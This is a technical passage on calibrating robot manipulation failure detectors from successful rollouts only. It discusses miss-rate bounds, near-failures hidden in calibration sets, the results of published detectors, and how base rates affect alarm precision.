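One way to bound missed failures is to assume a particular family of failures. Suppose the highest score in each successful rollout follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the highest score in each failed rollout follows one with the same standard deviation and a mean of at least 3. A threshold of 1.64 then gives 5% false alarms and at most 9% misses. If the mean for failures is actually 1, the detector misses 74% of them, but the calibration data are the same because they contain only successes. The bound is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about failures, and a new kind of failure can invalidate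 it without any change in the successful rollouts.

Another option is to assume a minimum separation, meaning that every failure reaches a score of at least g. Any threshold below g then catches every failure. Engineers can calculate the threshold from successful rollouts, but they need to know about failures to determine g.

Garov and Chaudhuri analyse the case where every abnormal input lies more than a known distance τ from every normal one. A detector that accepts an input only when it lies within τ of a recorded normal example then misses no abnormal input, even with a single recording. Further recordings only reduce false alarms. Applying this to robots would require a distance measure that places every failure more than τ from every success. In a raw camera image, a part seated slightly too high may change fewer pixels than a passing shadow. The number of successful rollouts needed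 to keep false alarms low can also grow very quickly with the number of quantities that vary between rollouts.

Using unlabelled rollouts avoids having to guess what failures look like. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, proposed adding an unlabelled sample that may contain both normal and abnormal cases. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) develops the idea and shows that detectors that flag low density in normal data implicitly assume abnormal cases are spread evenly over the region where normal data occur. These detectors can perform arbitrarily badly when that assumption is wrong. With enough unlabelled data, an algorithm can learn where the abnormal cases lie, even among normal-looking ones, because those regions contain more cases than the normal data would predict.

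An identity from the same paper gives the miss rate of a fixed detector. Let π be the failure rate, f the false-alarm rate, m the miss rate and a the share of all rollouts that trigger an alarm. Then

a = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f, so m = 1 − (a − (1 − π)f) / π.

In the running example, suppose the detector raises 61 alarms in 1,000 rollouts. With a failure rate of 2%, 20 rollouts fail. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 49 of the alarms are false. The other 12 are caught failures, so the detector misses about 8 of the 20 failures, or 40%.

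This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, f. If f is 6%, the formula gives 59 false alarms and a miss rate of 89%. If f is 4%, it gives about 22 caught failures, more than the arm's total number of failures. Each percentage point of error in f moves the estimated miss rate by 49 points, because successes outnumber failures 49 to 1. With only 99 calibration successes, the realised false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so the estimate would be useless.

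Even with f known exactly, chance variation in the number of alarms would give the estimate a standard deviation of about 38 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 57,000 rollouts. Blanchard and colleagues similarly find that the error bound for learning a detector grows in proportion to 1/π.

Engineers also need to know the failure rate. If they learn it by checking whether each rollout failed, they have already labelled the failures and can count how many the detector missed. With 20 labelled failures and a true miss rate of 40%, the miss rate estimated this way has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The identity is more useful when only totals are available, such as a warehouse's count of wrongly sorted parcels, and when failures are fairly common.

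Labelled failures allow the most direct bound on missed failures, because the ranking argument works for them as it does for successes. However, they are expensive to collect. The bound also assumes that future failures come from the same source as the labelled ones, so a bound calibrated on dropped cups wouldn't apply to wrongly sorted cups.

### If good scores separate failures anyway

Real failures may not resemble successes so closely. One of Xu and colleagues' design aims is a gap between the scores of successful and failed rollouts, and many detectors catch most of the failures they are tested on. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties that the impossibility theorems don't assume.

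This is a good reason to build such detectors, and the proof doesn't imply that they must perform badly. But the gap is an empirical fact about the failures tested. Engineers can measure it by running the detector on failed rollouts, and it can change with the task, the policy or the mix of failures. Calibrating on successes gives the same false-alarm guarantee whether the gap is large or absent.

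Rolland and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal images, and used its reconstruction error as an anomaly score. On their BotFails dataset of household and industrial tasks, anomalous cases scored higher than normal ones 49.9% of the time, about the same as chance. Engineers could still calibrate a threshold on that score with a valid 5% limit on false alarms.

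## Checking the calibration set for near-failures labelled as successes

The false-alarm bound depends on which rollouts the engineers count as successes. Some of these are near-failures, meaning successes that could easily have been failures. For example, a cup might slip, catch on a fingertip and stay in the gripper. Near-failures often have high failure scores, so including them in the calibration set can raise the threshold so far that the detector gives no alarm during fumbling it should interrupt.

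### What a success label hides

A binary label usually records only whether the object ended up where it should, so a rollout can be labelled a success even if the arm needed three attempts at a grasp or knocked over a glass on the way.

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked rollouts from existing simulated benchmarks against limits on force, tilt, slipping and the movement of nearby objects. On a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of successful rollouts broke at least one limit, depending on the policy. Many of these were probably not near-failures, since moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm was enough to break a limit. *SafeStage* (2026) gives each task a safety requirement and reports that 70.84% of successful rollouts violated the requirement for their task.

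Human graders can be more lenient. In *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), operators watched low-cost arms attempt 12 real tasks and marked each rollout as successful, suboptimal or failed. A suboptimal rollout reached the goal but with a poor-quality finish. Operators marked 690 policy rollouts successful and 89 suboptimal, so about 11% of the rollouts that reached the goal were suboptimal. The paper notes that operators used the suboptimal label conservatively.

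A loose success test can also pass rollouts in which the robot did the wrong thing. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) notes that benchmarks often report grasping success above 95% without checking which part of the object the robot grasped. When the task required a particular part, the best policy succeeded only 80% of the time.

### Errors from automatic labelling

Automatic labels save people from watching every rollout, but they introduce outright errors. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) found that 5 of 200 simulated scenes registered success after about 0.3 seconds, before the policy had done anything meaningful, because the box started directly above its goal. These scenes accounted for five of one policy's ten recorded successes. Kshirsagar and Rypkema excluded them and checked every other claimed success on video.

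*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) simulated a robot that judged its own success from joint sensors alone. Of the rollouts the robot labelled successful, 47.6% had failed when the task was passing a cube between two arms, and 31.8% had failed when it was inserting a peg. Bedi disturbed the objects to provoke failures, so these rates don't show how often real robots mislabel their rollouts. In peg insertion, a second detector using joint velocities caught only 65% of the false successes, while one using a camera image of the final state caught 94%. A label based on one sensor is therefore worth checking with another.

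A vision-language model can also judge success from video. *OSCAR* (2026) tested GPT-5 (August 2025) on 50 successful and 50 failed real-robot clips. GPT-5 labelled 33 of the successes and 5 of the failures as successful, so 13% of its success labels were wrong. On a robot that fails 2% of the time, the same error rates would make only about 0.3% of success labels wrong, because there would be far fewer failures to mislabel. But the model would still reject about a third of real successes. If it tends to reject the untidy ones, the remaining calibration set will be too clean and the threshold too low.

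A judge trained for one scene can do better. *AutoEval* (2025) fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 labelled images per scene to answer questions such as whether a drawer is open, and uses only classifiers with accuracy above 95%. However, an image of an open drawer doesn't show how hard the robot pulled. Training on robot failures doesn't always help. In *FailBench* (2026), which covers 2,197 manipulation attempts, every detector fine-tuned for robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. According to the paper, ordinary failures are often inconspicuous, such as a peg that stops just short of full insertion.

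### How near-failures move the threshold

In the running example, four of the 99 calibration rollouts score above the threshold. Suppose some of the 99 are near-failures labelled as successes, and they all score higher than every clean success.

| Hidden near-failures | What sets the threshold | False-alarm rate on clean successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95th smallest of 99 clean scores | 5% |
| 2 | 95th smallest of 97 clean scores | 3.1% |
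| 4 | highest of 95 clean scores | 1.0% |
| 5 | lowest near-failure score | at most 1.1% |

With four near-failures in the calibration set, a new clean success triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than all 95 clean ones, which happens with probability 1/96. The detector is less sensitive than the engineers intended, but it still catches any failure that scores higher than those 95.

A fifth near-failure can make the detector much worse. Suppose the highest clean score is 3 and the near-failures score 8 or more. The threshold is 3 with four near-failures and at least 8 with five, so a dropped cup with a maximum score of 6 would trigger an alarm only in the first case. With five, the detector misses every failure that scores below the lowest near-failure, and the measured false-alarm rate doesn't reveal this because it stays well under 5%.

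For n calibration rollouts, let j be (n + 1)α rounded down. If c near-failures score above all the clean successes, one of them sets the threshold when c ≥ j. Otherwise the false-alarm rate on clean successes is

(j − c) / (n + 1 − c).

At α = 5%, one near-failure is enough to set the threshold in a calibration set of 19 rollouts, while it takes 50 in a set of 999. Near-failures can therefore set the threshold once their share of the calibration set reaches roughly α, though chance also matters in small sets. If 3% of all labelled successes are near-failures, a random set of 99 still has an 18% chance of containing at least five, which is enough to set the threshold.

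The original guarantee still holds for the mixture of clean and doubtful successes. Let δ be the share of near-failures among labelled successes, f the alarm rate on clean successes and g the alarm rate on near-failures. Averaged over calibration sets,

(1 − δ)f + δg ≤ α.

If 11% of successes are near-failures, as with the suboptimal rollouts in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, a detector with a 5% false-alarm limit can raise alarms in at most about 44% of them, even if it never raises one in a clean success. The engineers may want alarms in near-failures, but under a binary label each of those alarms counts as false.

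The bound on the mixture also holds only if the proportions of clean successes and near-failures stay the same after deployment. Suppose a detector flags every near-failure and 1% of clean successes. If the robot moves to a more cluttered table where 20% of its successes are near-failures, the detector will raise alarms in about 21% of successful rollouts.

### Theory and experiments on contaminated data

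Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, study what happens when a calibration set of supposedly normal cases contains some outliers. For n₀ normal cases and n₁ outliers, they prove that

false-alarm rate on normal cases ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − q),

where q is the expected share of the outliers that score at or below the threshold. With 95 clean successes and four near-failures above the threshold, q is 0 and the formula gives 1/96, as in the table.

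The false-alarm rate falls below α if the outliers mostly score high, and can exceed α if they score low. A few low-scoring outliers make little difference. In the running example, four hidden failures that score below every clean success would raise the rate from 5% to 5.2%. A large share matters more. If 50 of the 99 rollouts were trivial successes like those of Kshirsagar and Rypkema, with very low scores because the robot barely moved, the threshold would be the 45th smallest score among the 49 real successes. A new real success would then exceed it 10% of the time.

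Bashari and colleagues say that earlier work by Einbinder and colleagues and by Sesia and colleagues found a similar tendency towards too few false alarms in classification with noisy labels, under certain assumptions. Sesia and colleagues correct for it by modelling how recorded labels differ from true ones. Because such a model is hard to estimate for outlier detection, Bashari and colleagues have a person check some of the labels instead.

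In their method, Label-Trim, a person labels the m highest-scoring calibration cases and removes only the true outliers. The engineers then recompute the threshold from the remaining cases. If m is at most α(n + 1), the false-alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n₀ + 1), with a further correction for any outliers left in the set. This correction lowers the bound when those outliers score high.

The tests of the method used nine datasets, none of them from robots. In six of them, the normal cases were photographs from one collection and the outliers were images from another. The results below are averages over those six, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%.

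| Treatment of the calibration set | False alarms with 1% / 3% / 5% outliers | Detection rate relative to no cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 0.8% / 0.5% / 0.4% | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Delete the highest scores without checking | 1.7% / 2.7% / 3.6% | 1.66 / 2.79 / 4.16 |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.8% | 1.17 / 1.52 / 1.79 |
| Remove every outlier | 1.0% / 1.0% / 0.9% | 1.17 / 1.55 / 1.96 |

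With 5% contamination, removing every outlier nearly doubled the detection rate, and Label-Trim achieved most of that gain with 50 labels. Labelling 50 randomly chosen cases and calibrating on the clean ones detected nothing, because a 1% target needs at least 99 calibration cases.

Robot near-failures could be harder to handle because clean and fumbled grasps differ by degree, whereas photographs of house numbers and frogs clearly come from different collections. Two reviewers could remove different rollouts and get different thresholds, so the method needs a definition of success that reviewers can apply consistently.

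### Why deleting high scores breaks the bound

Deleting rollouts with unusually high scores and recalibrating raises the false-alarm rate if those rollouts were clean. Suppose all 99 successes were clean and engineers delete the five with the highest scores. The procedure then takes the 91st smallest of the remaining 94 scores as the new threshold. That was also the 91st smallest of the original 99, so the false-alarm rate is 9%, although the engineers believe they have limited it to 5%. If they delete the five highest again, it rises to 14%.

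The ranking argument fails because the remaining calibration rollouts are no longer exchangeable with the next successful rollout. The engineers removed high scores from the calibration set, but nobody will remove them from future successes.

Excluding rollouts by a fixed rule that doesn't use the score avoids this problem. Suppose the engineers decide in advance that a strict success needs a single grasp attempt and a contact force below a set limit, and 10 of the 99 rollouts don't qualify. The threshold is then the 86th smallest of the remaining 89 scores, and a new strict success exceeds it with probability 4/90, or 4.4%. The rule may well exclude many high-scoring rollouts, but the bound still holds because the same rule defines which future rollouts count as strict successes.

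The bound does not cover successes outside that class. If the detector raised an alarm in every success that broke the strict rule, it would interrupt about 14% of the rollouts that would have reached the goal. The engineers would have to decide whether those interruptions were worthwhile.

A fixed limit on the failure score would also define a class of successes, but a useless one, because a guarantee for successes that score below, say, 3 excludes those most likely to trigger an alarm. A similar problem arises if the detector scores jerky movement and the engineers define strict success by smoothness.

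### Checks before calibration

Engineers should write down what counts as success before they look at any scores. The definition should cover the stages the robot must complete and the force, time and number of attempts it may use. *RoboEval* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2025) provides many of the necessary measurements for simulated tasks, including stage completion, collisions, slips and completion time. Fan and colleagues take their limits from safety standards, hardware limits and earlier benchmarks, so the limits don't depend on how the tested policies behave. They also switch off limits that conflict with the task, such as the tilt limit when the robot has to slide a bottle into a wine rack.

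Smoothness is a less reliable criterion. *Eval-Actions* (2026) grades rollouts on smoothness, along with completion, efficiency and visible collisions. But in 26 of 48 comparisons by Wang and colleagues, policies moved more smoothly than people demonstrating the same task, because people make small corrections when steering a robot. A strict smoothness limit could therefore exclude good demonstrations.

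Recording each criterion separately lets engineers change the definition of success later without rewatching every recording. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), for example, labels task success and safety violations independently, which gives four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure.

They should then review the highest-scoring successes, since those determine the threshold. In the running example, Label-Trim's theorem allows them to check five. If four are near-failures, 95 rollouts remain and the new threshold is the 92nd smallest score, which a clean success exceeds 4.2% of the time. Harmless novelty, such as a passer-by, can also cause a high score, so reviewers should not see the scores. The engineers can mix in some low-scoring rollouts so that reviewers don't expect every recording to contain a problem. With only 99 recordings, applying the written definition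 to all of them may be simplest.

The engineers should calibrate separately with the strict and loose definitions of success, and report both thresholds. If the thresholds are close, the doubtful labels have little effect. If the strict threshold is 2.6 and the loose one is 8, any failure whose score peaks between them triggers an alarm only under the strict definition. The engineers should decide which successes the guarantee needs to cover before they see the thresholds.

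The definition of success can also change how well a detector appears to perform. Xu and colleagues, for example, thought the slow, jerky successes might count as failures. Suppose 15 clean and 10 rough test rollouts reach the goal, and the detector raises alarms in all the rough ones and one clean one. The false-alarm rate is 44% (11 of 25) if the rough rollouts count as successes and 7% (1 of 15) if they count as failures.

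## Measured miss rates of detectors calibrated on successes

In published tests, detectors calibrated on successes have often caught most failures, but their miss rates range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the task, the score and the kind of failure.

The choice of score alone can account for almost the whole range of miss rates. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, three detectors used the same learned world model, the same wrist camera, and thresholds set at α = 5% from the same 19 successes per task. The detector that measured how poorly the latest image fit the range of images the model predicts given the robot's commands missed 4.4% of 320 failures. The one that compared the image with a single prediction missed 80.3%, and the one that measured how much 16 predictions differed from each other missed 95.9%.

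### What balanced accuracy can hide

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores in FAIL-Detect, calibrating on successes at α = 5%. They used four simulated tasks (putting a square on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame) and two tasks on a real two-armed robot (folding a towel and cleaning up a spill). The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot.

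If the false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, a balanced accuracy of 76% would mean the detector missed 43% of failures, and the real-robot average of 74% would mean it missed 47%.

These averages are also optimistic because they use whichever score did best in each test, while an engineer has to choose a score before seeing the failures. The most consistent score, logpZO, ranked in the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons on one type of simulated policy, and below the top three in the other five.

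Xu and colleagues also report a weighted accuracy, which gives more weight to catching failures when the policy succeeds more often. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time,

weighted accuracy = 0.9 × share of failures caught + 0.1 × share of successes left alone.

Since the second term can't exceed 0.1, the weighted accuracy gives a narrow range for the share of failures caught. On the peg task under familiar conditions, where policies succeeded about 90% of the time, the action-consistency detector STAC had a weighted accuracy of 0.38, so it caught between 31% and 42% of failures. Replacing its constant threshold with a time-varying one raised the weighted accuracy to 0.76, so STAC then caught between 73% and 84%.

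Switching to the time-varying threshold helped on the peg task but hurt on the can task, where policies succeeded 98% of the time. By the same calculation, STAC caught about 30% of can-task failures with the constant threshold and about 20% with the time-varying one. An engineer who tested only on the peg task would have chosen the worse threshold for the can task.

### One detector in five environments

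Römer and colleagues ran their detector, FIPER, and several competing detectors on the same rollouts, and they report miss and false-alarm rates for each environment. The table compares FIPER with logpZO and STAC. Each cell gives the miss rate first, then the false-alarm rate. Failure counts are approximate because they come from rounded success rates.

| Environment | Failures tested | FIPER | logpZO | STAC |
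|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks (simulated) | 140 | 25% / 43% | 43% / 23% | 91% / 14% |
| Stacking blocks (simulated) | 460 | 16% / 38% | 52% / 10% | 65% / 4% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block (simulated) | 200 | 2% / 56% | 83% / 7% | 51% / 7% |
| Folding a rope (real) | 10 | 0% / 30% | 46% / 24% | 31% / 36% |
| Pushing a chair (real) | 7 | 0% / 7% | 0% / 17% | 0% / 25% |

FIPER missed few failures, but in four of the five environments it raised alarms in at least 30% of successful rollouts. Its miss rate averaged 8% across the five environments. That average gives the chair task, with about seven failures, the same weight as the stacking task, with about 460. Counting every failed rollout equally raises the miss rate to about 14%, and counting every successful rollout equally raises the false-alarm rate from 35% to about 42%.

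STAC caught every failure on the chair task, but in block sorting it did worse than random alarms, flagging 9% of failures and 14% of successes. Römer and colleagues explain that STAC tends to react when a policy commits to one of several good ways of doing a task, because the policy's plan then changes abruptly. A robot deciding which block to push first can therefore look inconsistent while working normally.

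The table uses the threshold type that worked best for each detector, so differences in miss rate partly reflect different false-alarm rates. FIPER's time-varying threshold from two groups of successes allows a fairer comparison, because it gives FIPER the same average false-alarm rate as logpZO, 16%. With that threshold, FIPER missed 28% of failures, compared with 45% for logpZO, a smaller advantage than the average miss rates of 8% and 45% suggest.

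### One detector on twenty kinds of failure

The surgical-robot study tested two tasks in simulation, picking up a needle and placing a ring over a post, and two on a real robot, pulling back tissue and inserting a shunt. Its 320 failed rollouts covered 20 kinds of failure, with 20 rollouts for each kind tested in simulation and 10 for each kind tested on the real robot. The policy failed on its own in 90 of them, and the researchers induced the other 230 failures by interfering with the scene, the cameras or the robot's movements. The table gives the miss rates of the main score for each camera.

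| Failures | Number | Missed by wrist camera | Missed by fixed camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping or holding | 90 | 3.3% | 75.6% |
| Position or alignment | 50 | 18.0% | 82.0% |
| Disturbed scene | 80 | 1.3% | 22.5% |
| Sensing or movement faults | 100 | 1.0% | 45.0% |
| *All natural failures* | 90 | 12.2% | 80.0% |
| *All induced failures* | 230 | 1.3% | 43.5% |
| **All failures** | 320 | 4.4% | 53.8% |

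In the 80 successful test rollouts, the wrist camera raised two false alarms and the fixed camera none.

With the wrist camera, the detector missed 14 failures, 11 of which were natural, meaning the policy made the mistake without interference. Its overall miss rate of 4.4% therefore understates how often it misses natural failures. In seven of the natural failures it missed, the robot didn't line up the ring with the post. The detector caught all 40 blood-droplet failures. A blood droplet on the lens changes the whole image, whereas a slightly misplaced ring may look much like a correctly placed one.

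The fixed camera was especially poor at detecting natural failures. It missed all 60 rollouts in which the robot held the needle or the ring insecurely or misaligned the ring with the post.

The study also tested a version of logpZO on the same recordings. With the wrist camera, it missed 38.1% of failures at the same 2.5% false-alarm rate as the main score. It caught all ten misaligned shunt insertions, two more than the main score, but none of the 20 rollouts in which the arm drifted sideways while holding the ring, all of which the main score caught. Compared with using the main score alone, accepting an alarm from either score lowered the miss rate from 4.4% to 2.8% and raised the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 3.8%.

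### Results without a fixed threshold

Some papers measure how well a score ranks failures above successes across all possible thresholds. This is useful for comparing scores, but it doesn't give the miss rate at the threshold an engineer would use.

Seligmann and colleagues tested their detector, VLA-FAIL, with two VLAs on six real tasks and a large simulated benchmark. The detector raises an alarm if the policy's internal activations look unfamiliar or its consecutive action chunks are inconsistent. Their main measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the precision averaged over every possible share of failures caught. A value of 1 means every failure scored higher than every success. Random alarms would give a value equal to the failure rate.

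The detector scored 1.00 on a kitchen task with X-VLA, a VLA, and 0.63 on a task with cups using another VLA, π0.5. On the simulated benchmark, it averaged 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5. These differences may partly reflect how often each policy failed, since a detector with the same ranking ability scores higher when failures are more common.

Combining the two signals made VLA-FAIL more consistent across tasks, but the combination sometimes did worse than one signal alone. On the kitchen task with π0.5, action disagreement alone scored 0.99, unfamiliar activations alone scored 0.62, and the combination scored 0.74. Seligmann and colleagues say the detector can miss failures in which both signals stay normal, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions. They warn against relying on it alone for safety, especially around people.

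Rolland and colleagues report how often each detector scored an anomalous case higher than a normal one. FIDeL's image comparison did so 70.5% of the time on their BotFails dataset and 86.7% of the time on a real soldering task, compared with 65.2% and 82.6% for logpZO.

A detector with a ranking figure of 86.7% can miss far more than 13% of anomalies at a strict threshold. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases both follow normal distributions with the same spread, this detector would miss about 53% of anomalies at a 5% false-alarm rate, and one with a ranking figure of 70.5% would miss about 81%. These miss rates are only illustrations, since real scores may have other distributions.

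FIDeL's ranking figures also cover anomalies in general, including harmless ones, which its vision-language filter then tries to remove. Rolland and colleagues report that the complete system improved failure-detection accuracy on BotFails by 17.38% over existing methods. Like balanced accuracy, that figure combines misses and false alarms, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching more failures.

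### How to read a reported miss rate

A miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate from the same test. On the chair task, Römer and colleagues tested a detector that measures how far each observation lies from clusters of familiar ones. It caught every failure, but it also raised an alarm almost immediately in every successful rollout. The chair started in unfamiliar positions, so the observations may have looked unusual from the first image.

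A measured miss rate is less certain when the test includes fewer failures. On the towel task under familiar conditions, one of Xu and colleagues' policies succeeded in 96% of 50 rollouts, so only two failed. A detector that caught both would have a measured miss rate of zero, but the 95% upper confidence limit on its true miss rate would be about 78%, because a detector that misses 78% of failures still has about a 5% chance of catching both. For the rope task, where FIPER caught all ten failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 26%.

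The simulated tests are much larger. When Xu and colleagues moved the camera during the frame-assembly task, one policy failed in about 940 of 2,000 rollouts. A miss rate measured from that many failures has little sampling error, but it may not carry over to a real robot.

A measured miss rate is also too low if researchers chose the detector's settings using the test failures. Suppose eight useless detectors each raise an alarm in a random half of rollouts, and the test contains two failures. There is a 90% chance that at least one detector catches both, and reporting only that detector would give a miss rate of zero.

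Römer and colleagues chose FIPER's threshold type and the number of recent steps it considers by comparing results across the five test environments. They used the same threshold type everywhere, which limited how closely the detector could fit any one environment. They also averaged the results over ten values of α instead of picking the best. Still, testing FIPER in new environments would give a fairer estimate of its miss rate.

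The surgical-robot study fixed the thresholds behind its 4.4% miss rate before testing. It also reports a 3.1% miss rate, but the thresholds for that figure were chosen afterwards to allow 5% false alarms in the test successes, so engineers couldn't have known them in advance. Across four training runs with different random seeds, the miss rate averaged 6.6% and the false-alarm rate averaged 4.7%. For someone who plans to train the detector again, the 6.6% average is a better guide than 4.4%.

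Alarm timing also matters. On the peg task, STAC with its constant threshold took an average of 352 steps to detect a failure, while successful rollouts averaged 151 steps (standard deviation 20). A fixed timer set to 250 steps would have raised the alarm about 100 steps sooner on average, without needing a failure score. With the time-varying threshold, STAC's average fell to 119 steps.

The surgical-robot study counted only alarms at or after the failure onset, so its figures are not miss rates for early detection. For failures detected using the wrist camera, the average delay was 0.98 seconds, ranging from 0.07 seconds when blood covered the lens to 3.4 seconds when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. Such alarms may come soon enough to stop a robot from repeating a failed grasp, but too late to prevent a dropped needle.

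The overall miss rate depends on the mix of failures in the test. In the ring task, the surgical-robot study tested six kinds of failure equally often, and the wrist-camera detector missed 8 of 120, or 6.7%. Seven of those misses were misalignments with the post. If misalignments made up half of the failures in actual use, and the other five kinds stayed equally common, the same detector with the same threshold would miss about 18% of failures.

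## Judging alarms, silence and safety when failures are rare

A robot's operator has to decide whether to step in, both when the detector raises an alarm and when it stays silent. That decision depends on how likely the rollout is to fail given the alarm or silence. Bayes' rule gives this probability from the failure rate, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, but success-only calibration leaves the miss rate unknown.

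### What an alarm or a silence tells the operator

Let π be the failure rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. Caught failures make up a share π(1 − m) of all rollouts, and false alarms make up (1 − π)f. Precision is the share of alarms that come from failing rollouts, so

precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

Missed failures make up πm of all rollouts, and quiet successes make up (1 − π)(1 − f). The chance that a silent rollout fails is therefore

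P(failure | no alarm) = πm / (πm + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

In the running example, the arm fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts, and the engineers expect 49 false alarms. The table shows what alarms and silence would mean at four miss rates.

| Detector | Caught failures | Missed failures | Precision | Silent rollouts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every failure | 20 | 0 | 29% | 0% |
| Catches 80% | 16 | 4 | 25% | 0.4% |
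| No better than chance | 1 | 19 | 2% | 2% |
| Misses every failure | 0 | 20 | 0% | 2.1% |

Suppose 20 of 1,000 rollouts fail. If the detector catches 80% of failures, it raises 16 true alarms and 49 false ones, and 4 of the 935 silent rollouts fail. A rollout that triggers an alarm is then about 12 times as likely to fail as the average rollout, and a silent one is about a fifth as likely. If the detector is no better than chance, a rollout has a 2% chance of failing whether or not an alarm sounds, so the operator might as well ignore the detector.

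The engineers can't distinguish these four detectors using success-only calibration, but they know before deployment that most alarms will be false. With 49 false alarms and only 20 failures to catch, precision can't exceed 29%. They don't know whether a quarter of the alarms will be real or none.

The same calculation is often easier in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of failure by (1 − m)/f, and silence multiplies them by m/(1 − f). The arm's odds of failure are 1 to 49. If the detector catches 80% of failures, an alarm multiplies those odds by 16, which gives 16 to 49.

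### How the failure rate changes precision

The next table keeps the detector fixed, with 80% of failures caught and 5% false alarms, and changes only how often the policy fails.

| Failure rate | Caught failures per 10,000 rollouts | False alarms per 10,000 rollouts | Precision | Silent rollouts that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 17% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 0.4% |
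| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% | 0.02% |

As the policy improves, each alarm is less likely to be real. Suppose a rollout takes two minutes and the arm runs for 40 hours a week. If 0.1% of rollouts fail, the operator hears a false alarm about every 40 minutes and a real one about once a week.

Axelsson (2000) gave the classic account of this problem, for programs that detect computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. A detector that catches both needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms are real.

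Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a detector. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, catching 100% of intrusions instead of 70% raises precision only from 58% to 66%. Misses can still greatly reduce precision when a robot failure detector catches few failures. In the running example, going from 80% to 100% of failures caught adds four points of precision, but a detector that catches only 5% has a precision of 2%. Axelsson's conclusion holds for detectors that already catch a good share of failures, and success-only calibration can't establish that a detector does.

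He also considered how people react to false alarms. Nobody had studied this in intrusion detection, but research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. Robot operators may tolerate more false alarms if they can check each one with a glance at the arm, and may well tolerate fewer if they have to walk over and restart the task each time.

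Silence has the opposite problem, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means that nothing is wrong, however poor the detector is. A robot that fails in 0.1% of rollouts succeeds in 99.9% of them even with the detector switched off. A 99.9% success rate among silent rollouts would therefore mostly reflect the policy and give almost no evidence that the detector works. It is more useful to compare the failure rate among silent rollouts with the overall failure rate.

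### False-alarm limits for useful alarms

Suppose the engineers want at least half of all alarms to be real. There must then be no more false alarms than caught failures, so (1 − π)f ≤ π(1 − m), which gives

f ≤ π(1 − m) / (1 − π).

For a precision target p, the right-hand side gains a factor of (1 − p)/p. A target of 80% therefore allows a quarter of the false-alarm rate that a target of 50% allows.

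If 2% of rollouts fail and the detector catches 80% of failures, it catches 16 failures in 1,000 rollouts. To keep precision at 50% or higher, it can raise at most 16 false alarms in the 980 successes, a rate of 1.6%. Calibrating to a false-alarm rate α requires n successful rollouts with (n + 1)α ≥ 1, which here means at least 61. At a failure rate of 0.1%, with the same share caught, the false-alarm limit falls to 0.08% and the minimum rises to 1,248 successes.

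Those minimums keep the false-alarm rate within the limit only on average over calibration sets. If the engineers set the threshold at the highest calibration score, they would need 182 successes in the first case and 3,740 in the second to be 95% confident that that particular threshold meets the limit.

Collecting either minimum set of successes would produce only about one failure. If 2% of rollouts fail, collecting 61 successes takes about 62 rollouts, and if 0.1% fail, collecting 1,248 takes about 1,249. So engineers can have enough successes to set a strict false-alarm limit long before they have enough failures to check the assumption that the detector catches 80% of them.

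The stricter threshold also makes that assumption less likely to hold. Suppose, for example, that the highest scores of successes and failures follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the detector catches 80% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. At 1.6% false alarms, it would catch 64%, and precision on the arm that fails 2% of the time would be 44%. At 0.08%, it would catch 25%, and precision on the arm that fails 0.1% of the time would be 24%. In both cases, the engineers would meet their calculated false-alarm limit but fall short of 50% precision.

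Acting on every alarm can be worthwhile even when precision is below 50%, provided that stopping the robot prevents the failure and the failures prevented outweigh the needless stops. With 16 real alarms and 49 false ones, a failure has to be about three times as bad as a needless stop. With 0.1% failures and the original 5% false-alarm rate, it has to be about 62 times as bad. That might easily be true of smashing an expensive instrument, but not of dropping a sponge.

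### Why failure-rich test sets flatter precision

Researchers need failures to measure a miss rate, so they tend to test on tasks where the policy fails often. Podolinsky and colleagues found that their policies rarely failed on one standard simulated benchmark, so they obstructed the main camera's view in half of the rollouts to get more failures. On a harder benchmark, LIBERO-X, 1,258 of 2,180 rollouts (58%) failed, as did 254 of 399 (64%) on their real arm.

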